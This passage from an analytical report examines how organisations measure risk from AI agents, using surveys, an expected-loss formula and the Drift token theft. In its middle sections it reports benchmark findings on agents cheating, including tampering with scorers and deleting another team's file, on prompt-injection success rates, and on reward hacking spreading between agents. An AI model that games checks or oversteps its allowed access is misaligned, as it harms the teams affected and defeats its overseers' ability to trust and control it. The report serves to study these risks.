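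The samples are rarely random. Survey firms often recruit from panels of people who have agreed to answer questions, and several of these surveys accepted only organisations that already used or were considering AI, so their percentages don't represent companies in general. In EMA's sample, 71% of respondents worked for organisations headquartered in North America. Okta's sample was 33% British, 25% Japanese and only 14% American, so its global averages largely reflect Britain and Japan.

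Small samples add random error. If EMA's 202 respondents were a random sample, the true share granting least access could plausibly be from about 27% to 40%. That range is too narrow to explain the gap between 94% and 33%. Okta's country comparisons are much weaker. Okta reports that German security chiefs were the most confident in their oversight of agents, although 58% rated their governance in the two least mature categories. Only about 26 respondents were German, so the true figure could plausibly be from 40% to 75%. A larger sample would narrow these ranges, but it wouldn't correct for bias in who agreed to take part.

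Respondents also have different ideas of what an agent is. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, for the identity company Strata, 58% of organisations estimated that they had 1 to 100 agents. The announcement, which CIO Influence carried, says the answers about numbers "highlight confusion" over what an autonomous AI agent is. At Palo Alto Networks' ratio of 79 agents per person, a company with 100 agents would have fewer than two employees, so the two results can't describe the same kind of agent.

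Finally, respondents can't report agents or incidents that they don't know about. If the invented company had nobody to review its alerts, its security chief could honestly report no incidents. The share of organisations that report an incident therefore depends on detection as well as on agents' behaviour:

share reporting an incident = share that had one × share of those that noticed

Suppose 80% of organisations in each of two groups had an incident. If half of the affected organisations noticed in the first group and nine in ten noticed in the second, 40% of the first group and 72% of the second would report one. The second group would look worse because it had better monitoring, even though its agents behaved no differently.

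### Whether the surveys agree

The main reply to these criticisms is that many surveys with different sponsors find the same gap between how fast organisations deploy agents and how well they control them. Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Salt Security’s State of AI and API security report* (2026) calls this a recurring finding in most of the research the firm sees and conducts. If one sponsor had distorted its results, the other surveys should have found something different.

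This reply works only if the surveys asked similar questions. Their questions about incidents were not very similar:

| Survey | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Trellix | An AI agent or other autonomous system linked to an insider incident | 95% |
| Delinea, September | An AI tool or agent accessing sensitive information beyond its task, experienced or suspected | 87% |
| Cequence and EMA | An agent acting outside its scope, including near misses | 65% |
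| Cloud Security Alliance for Token Security | At least one incident related to an agent | 65% |
| Salt Security | An unintended, unexpected or unauthorised action, confirmed or suspected | 49.8% |

All five surveys found that such events are common, but their figures differ. Trellix's 95% includes any link to an incident, however minor. EMA's 65% consists of 29% that reported a measurable impact and 36% that caught a near miss, so counting only actual impact would move it from the middle of the table to the bottom. An average of the five shares would have no clear meaning.

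Questions about automatic controls are a better match. According to Cloud Security Alliance figures from the Token Security survey, only 11% automatically block an agent that exceeds its scope, while 38% require a person's approval and 24% require a log entry. Salt Security's 17.5% and EMA's 32% are also for software that stops an agent without waiting for a person, although EMA's question adds detection and a time limit. Checks on each action as it happens are more common. About 51% of Delinea's respondents checked AI access against policy in real time, 34% of EMA's evaluated authorisation when an agent attempted a specific action, and 32% of Aembit's used runtime checks to control agents' high-impact actions.

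The surveys could still agree because they share a fault, just as the device scan and gateway log both tend to miss agents on the same neglected laptops. The sponsors all benefit from findings that worry buyers, and most respondents work in IT or security, where such findings can justify a bigger budget. The Cloud Security Alliance also ran several of the surveys for different sponsors, so they aren't fully independent.

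However, people responsible for a control have a reason to overstate how well it works, so their admissions that they lack one deserve some weight. Most of the organisations surveyed probably can't stop an agent automatically. The surveys don't establish whether the share that can is nearer 11% or 32%, and they are weaker evidence about organisations that haven't adopted agents.

Survey results on audit readiness can conflict. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, 84% of organisations in the Strata survey doubted that they could pass a compliance audit focused on agents' behaviour or access controls. In October, Delinea (2026) reported that 95% of 1,000 senior finance and finance technology leaders were confident their access controls would withstand an external audit. The finance leaders were judging access controls in general, which auditors have examined for years, whereas the Strata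 respondents were judging controls on agents. However, 26% of the finance leaders reported access problems that auditors had found in consecutive years, which weakens the case for their confidence.

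## What these measures can and cannot show about risk

Surveys can show how many organisations had an incident, but not how much the incidents cost or what would have reduced the cost. A simple formula for expected loss helps show how each of the four measures relates to that cost.

### A formula for expected loss

For each agent, multiply the number of incidents expected in a year by the harm done per minute and the number of minutes the agent keeps its access. Then add up the results:

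expected loss per year = sum over all agents of (incidents per year × harm per minute × minutes until access ends)

The minutes run from the start of the incident:

minutes until access ends = time to detect + time to decide + time to revoke

Suppose each of the invented company's 6,500 known agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an incident in a year, and access ends after 300 minutes. An incident costs $50 a minute if the agent is one of the 1,300 that can reach sensitive data, and $1 a minute if it is one of the other 5,200:

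0.001 × (1,300 × $50 + 5,200 × $1) × 300 = $21,060

Multiplying agents per device by the number of devices, then correcting for coverage, gives the number of device-based agents to include in the total. If the company actually has 8,000 agents with the same mix of access, the expected loss is about $25,900. The access measure separates agents that can do a lot of harm per minute from those that can't, and here the 1,300 agents in the first group account for 93% of the loss. Time to revoke is the last part of the duration. Alert frequency isn't in the formula. An alert can shorten the time to detect, but the number of alerts a day doesn't show how soon anyone noticed the real ones.

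None of the four measures shows how likely an incident is. If that chance were 1 in 100, the expected loss would be $210,600, and the company's dashboard could look almost the same, because harmful actions are too rare to change the alert count much. The measures also omit the time to detect an incident. A company can measure this only for incidents it eventually discovers, so its average leaves out the worst cases.

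The formula also leaves out whether anyone can undo the harm. Suppose an agent changes the bank details of 40 employees on the 10th of the month, and the company pays salaries on the 28th. If somebody notices before the 28th, correcting the details takes an hour or two. After that, the company has to recover 40 salaries from other people's accounts. By contrast, if an agent emails 40 medical records to a stranger, the company can't undo the disclosure even if somebody notices within a minute.

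### Detection time against revocation time

If a company cuts its time to revoke from 15 minutes to 1, the benefit depends on how long the incident had already been running. The table leaves out the time to decide, and including it would make the benefit even smaller.

| Time to detect | Total with 15-minute revocation | Total with 1-minute revocation | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 16 minutes | 2 minutes | 88% |
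| 1 hour | 75 minutes | 61 minutes | 19% |
| 7 hours | 435 minutes | 421 minutes | 3% |
| 1 day | 1,455 minutes | 1,441 minutes | 1% |

The seven-hour row matches the average detection time that security chiefs reported to Trellix. A company with that detection time would gain far more from faster detection than from faster revocation. Halving a day-long detection time saves 720 minutes, about 51 times as much as the faster revocation saves. Very fast revocation is worth paying for mainly where software detects the problem and orders the revocation itself.

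These percentages are based on the assumption that harm builds up at a steady rate, which is often wrong. If an agent copies an entire customer database in its first four minutes and then does nothing, cutting the total from 1,455 minutes to 1,441 does not reduce the loss, while cutting it from 16 to 2 halves it. If an attacker spends days looking around before taking anything, ending the access at any time before the theft prevents nearly all of the harm.

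### Why a count treats unlike agents alike

The chance of an incident varies greatly between AI models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. For example, one agent asked to free space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

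OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the rate was 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. If each of the invented company's 6,500 agents attempted one such task a day, the company could expect 52 cheats a day with GPT-6.2 Astra and about 4,080 with Gemini 3.8 Flash, even though the number of agents per laptop would be the same.

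These rates don't carry over to everyday work, because the scenarios probably offer more opportunities to cheat than most office tasks do. Small differences between models also mean little. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1%. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, treats the cheating rates in its own tests as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases. However, these limitations could not account for a 78-fold difference.

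A model that rarely cheats may still be easy to manipulate. Gray Swan also tests prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content the agent reads. iAfrica reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon, the best result, and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, 94.3% would correspond to about 17% per attempt. The injection result matters more than the cheating rate for the invented company's 65 agents that can read outside content, reach sensitive data and send data out. For an agent that reads only internal files, the cheating rate is probably the better guide. An inventory that records which model each agent runs on would let the company use both measures.

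Access can matter even more than the model. Two other hypothetical companies each have 1,000 laptops. One has 2,000 agents that summarise public news, and the other has one agent that can change payroll. In both companies, each agent has a 5% chance of an incident in a year, and revoking access takes 100 minutes. During an incident, a news agent causes $0.20 of harm a minute and the payroll agent causes $5,000.

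| | Company with news agents | Company with a payroll agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agents per laptop | 2 | 0.001 |
| Agents that can change or read sensitive data | 0 | 1 |
| False alerts a day, at 200 actions per agent and a 0.1% false alarm rate | 400 | 0.2 |
| Time to revoke | Same | Same |
| Expected loss per year | $2,000 | $25,000 |

The company with the larger expected loss scores far better on agents per laptop and alerts. Only the access measure ranks the two companies correctly, though it would still be 1 if the agent could only read payroll.

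A count of agents also leaves out their effect on one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If the invented company found a 2% cheating rate among agents working alone, it would expect about 5 cheats among 256 connected agents, but the number would be closer to 113 if every agent had a cheating neighbour.

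In Vaid's experiments, 34% of agents cheated after seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected. On a new problem with an empty shared record, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record. Revoking the first agent's access may therefore not end the incident. The company would also have to remove the cheat from shared records and check the agents that had read it.

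### The theft of Drift's access tokens

The theft of access tokens from Drift in August 2025 is a good test of the four measures because several of the organisations involved published dates. Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Its maker, Salesloft, held tokens that let the agent use each customer's other software, most often the customer database Salesforce. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives Google's account. Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* has the maker's notices and a summary of the investigation by Mandiant, Google's security firm. Cloudflare (2025) describes the attack from a customer's perspective.

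| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March | Start of the intrusion, according to Mandiant |
| March to June | The attacker downloads code from Salesloft's GitHub account and explores its systems, then later takes customers' tokens from Drift's cloud |
| 8 to 18 August | The attacker uses the tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts |
| 12 August, 22:14 | First login to Cloudflare's Salesforce account |
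| 17 August, 11:11 to 11:15 | Export of the text of Cloudflare's support cases |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's Salesforce tokens |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |
| 28 August | Google confirms that the attacker also had tokens for Drift's email connection |

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

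**Agents per device** would have given no warning. Drift ran in Salesloft's cloud, so a device scan wouldn't have listed it, and even a perfect inventory would have shown only one ordinary chat agent. Knowing which agents were in use was more useful afterwards. Elastic, a software company, was not notified that it was affected, but it knew it used Drift, so it investigated and found one exposed email account. Cloudflare says it had no indication that Salesloft's public notice of 20 August might concern its systems until it was notified three days later.

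**Access to sensitive data** would have been the best warning, though an incomplete one. Drift's token let its holder read the text of every support case at Cloudflare. A website chat agent probably doesn't need that much access, and a narrower token would have limited the loss no matter who held it. But the attacker was mainly looking for passwords and keys, which customers had pasted into support cases even though Cloudflare doesn't ask for them there. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. A search for data labelled as sensitive might have flagged the customer contacts but missed these credentials.

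The number of **alerts** would also have been little help, but an alert on the attacker's first login to Cloudflare's account could have helped. Salesloft told customers that Drift's traffic should come only from a known set of internet addresses, and that they should treat a successful connection from anywhere else as suspect. That first login came from an address that Salesloft later listed as malicious. An alert on it would have come four and a half days before the export finished, compared with 3 minutes and 22 seconds for an alert on the export itself. Someone would still have had to read the alert, and at the invented company, where reviewers get through 18% of alerts, a randomly chosen one would probably have gone unread that day. A rule that refused unknown addresses would have worked without anyone reading an alert, although customers may not have had Salesloft's list of known addresses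 before the attack.

A shorter **time to revoke** would have made almost no difference to the thefts from Salesforce. In its first notice, Salesloft said it had detected the problem and revoked the connections on the same day. The exports had begun 12 days earlier and had already stopped, since Google last saw one on 18 August. Revoking the tokens within one minute of the decision would have saved no customer's data. Shorter-lived access tokens wouldn't have helped much either, because the attacker also had the refresh tokens needed to obtain new ones.

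Salesloft's same-day revocation also covered only part of the access. The company first said that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. Google later found out about the email tokens and revoked them around 28 August, eight days after the first removal. Customers who had connected Drift to other software with API keys had to disable those keys themselves with each provider. The time to revoke was less than a day, about eight days, or longer, depending on which connections a company counts.

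Okta blames the lack of a shared way to revoke access. Each customer's systems checked Drift's tokens separately, so no customer could warn another. This is reasonable for the days before 20 August. If one customer had noticed strange activity on 9 August and a shared signal had reached the rest, Cloudflare could have blocked the token more than a week before its data was taken. But someone would have had to notice the activity first, and Okta's proposal doesn't help with that.

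The harm also continued after the access ended, because the attacker could use the stolen passwords and keys until their owners replaced them. As far as the published accounts show, the chat agent did nothing wrong. The weakness was in the vendor's own systems, which none of the four measures covers, so a model with a cheating rate of zero would have been just as exposed.

### List every agent first, or limit access first

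Security specialists disagree about where a company should begin. Andrew Obadiaru, the security chief at the penetration testing firm Cobalt, told Columbus that the first step is "to know what you have", and the next is to map each agent to its effective permissions. Obadiaru, a former auditor, argues that nobody can enforce a policy on an agent without knowing that it exists, what it connects to and whose permissions it has inherited.

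Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio is more worried about delay. Nandakumara told Zorz that it is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, so organisations plan to restrict it once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes." Zorz describes the alternative as an allow-list, a short list of the systems and data an agent may use and the actions it may take, enforced from outside the agent. In Illumio's survey, most respondents agreed that limiting AI's access matters more than predicting every threat, but only a quarter chose defining an agent's permissions as one of their two main controls.

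The disagreement partly depends on whether a limit can restrict an agent that nobody has listed. A limit on the data sometimes can. If the payroll system returns only one record per request, that limit applies to every program, including the 1,500 or so agents that the invented company hasn't found. A rule that admits only approved agents is weaker because it misses agents that use a person's login, as the payroll analyst's agent did. To stop that agent, the company would have had to restrict what the analyst could do or know that the agent existed.

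In the loss formula, a limit reduces the harm per minute at once, but a list doesn't reduce any term until somebody acts on it. A company that can name its ten most sensitive data stores should therefore probably restrict those now, while building the list. Obadiaru's order makes more sense for the next step, cutting the permissions of individual agents, because a company that doesn't know what an agent is for may break something people depend on. The two positions are also closer than they look, since Nandakumara thinks an agent without a named owner shouldn't be in production, and a company can't apply that rule without some kind of list.

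### What happens when a measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to become less reliable once people have a target to meet. An organisation can easily improve its figures on any of the four measures without improving security.

| Target | Easy way to meet it | Effect on risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer agents per laptop | Merge several agents into one with all their permissions | Higher, because one mistake or stolen key reaches more |
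| Fewer agents with access to sensitive data | Remove the label from a data store | Unchanged, but harder to see |
| Fewer alerts | Raise the threshold | Higher, because more harmful actions go unnoticed |
| Shorter time to revoke | Record the decision only when an administrator is ready to act | Unchanged, because the delay moves to a period nobody measures |

Merging is the most dangerous of these. Suppose the invented company has one agent that reads customers' emails, one that reads payroll and one that sends messages outside the company, and the three don't exchange data. None of them can leak payroll to a stranger. If a manager merges them to meet a target, the count falls by two, and the merged agent can leak payroll. But merging ten duplicates with the same permissions would be an improvement, so the company needs to look at permissions per agent as well as the number of agents.

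Supporting measures are just as easy to distort. If the five alert reviewers spent five minutes on each alert instead of ten, the share reviewed in time would rise from 18% to 37%, but the reviewers would probably miss more problems. The company could also raise its share of agents with owners from 60% to 100% by naming one manager as the owner of the 2,600 agents that have none.

The shortcut is easier to spot if a second measure gets worse when someone takes it. Planted test events reveal a raised threshold, and the time from trigger to decision reveals a decision that someone recorded late. Random checks with owners would show whether the manager knew about those 2,600 agents.

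### Activity, effect and evidence that measures predict breaches

The December 2024 edition of NIST's measurement guide for information security, SP 800-55, distinguishes measures of implementation (whether a control is in place), effectiveness (whether it works as intended), efficiency (how promptly it works) and impact (what it does for the organisation's mission). Time to revoke is a measure of efficiency, and the share of planted events that raise an alert is a measure of effectiveness. Agents per device is none of these, because it describes what the company has to protect rather than how well a control protects it.

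Teams often report activity as if it showed a reduction in risk. The invented company could review all 1,300 agents that can reach sensitive data and report that its access reviews were 100% complete. But if the reviewers had approved every agent, about 910 would still have access they don't need. The number of agents that lost unneeded access would be a better measure, and the cost of incidents involving those agents would be better still, though slow to collect.

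There is some evidence that security measurements can predict breaches, but it is about networks, not agents. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015), Liu, Sarabi and colleagues trained a classifier on 258 features of organisations' networks that anyone could observe from outside, such as misconfigured servers and spam coming from the network. When they tested it against more than 1,000 incident reports from 2013 and 2014, it identified 90% of the organisations that had incidents and wrongly flagged 10% of the others.

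That is a strong result for predicting breaches without an organisation's cooperation, but it is less useful for singling out organisations. If 1 in 100 organisations had a reported incident in a year, the classifier would flag 1,080 out of every 10,000, and only 90 of those (8%) would have one. The record of incidents is also incomplete, because many organisations never disclose theirs.

Some studies have found that organisations that spent more on security, or installed more updates, suffered more compromises. In their 2021 review, *SoK: Quantifying Cyber Risk*, Woods and Böhme argue that these results are misleading because they leave out how attractive an organisation is to attackers and how much it has exposed. Studies that account for both find that better security goes with fewer compromises, especially when they combine several indicators of security.

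A simple comparison between organisations can't show whether agents cause incidents. A large bank will probably have more agents, alerts and attackers than a small furniture maker, so the comparison would link all three to incidents even if agents caused none of the incidents.

No published study appears to have recorded any of the four agent measures at a group of organisations and then tested whether they predicted later incidents. Such a study would need to record the measures first, follow the organisations for a year or more, and account for their size, industry and ability to detect incidents. If 10% of organisations that scored well on a measure and 20% of those that scored poorly had a serious incident in a year, the study would need about 200 organisations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

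One company can't settle from its own records whether improving these measures reduces incidents. If each agent had a 1 in 1,000 chance of an incident in a year, the invented company would expect 6.5 incidents a year. If it then improved all four measures and had only three incidents the next year, the drop could easily be luck. Even if nothing had changed, it would have three or fewer incidents in about 11% of years.
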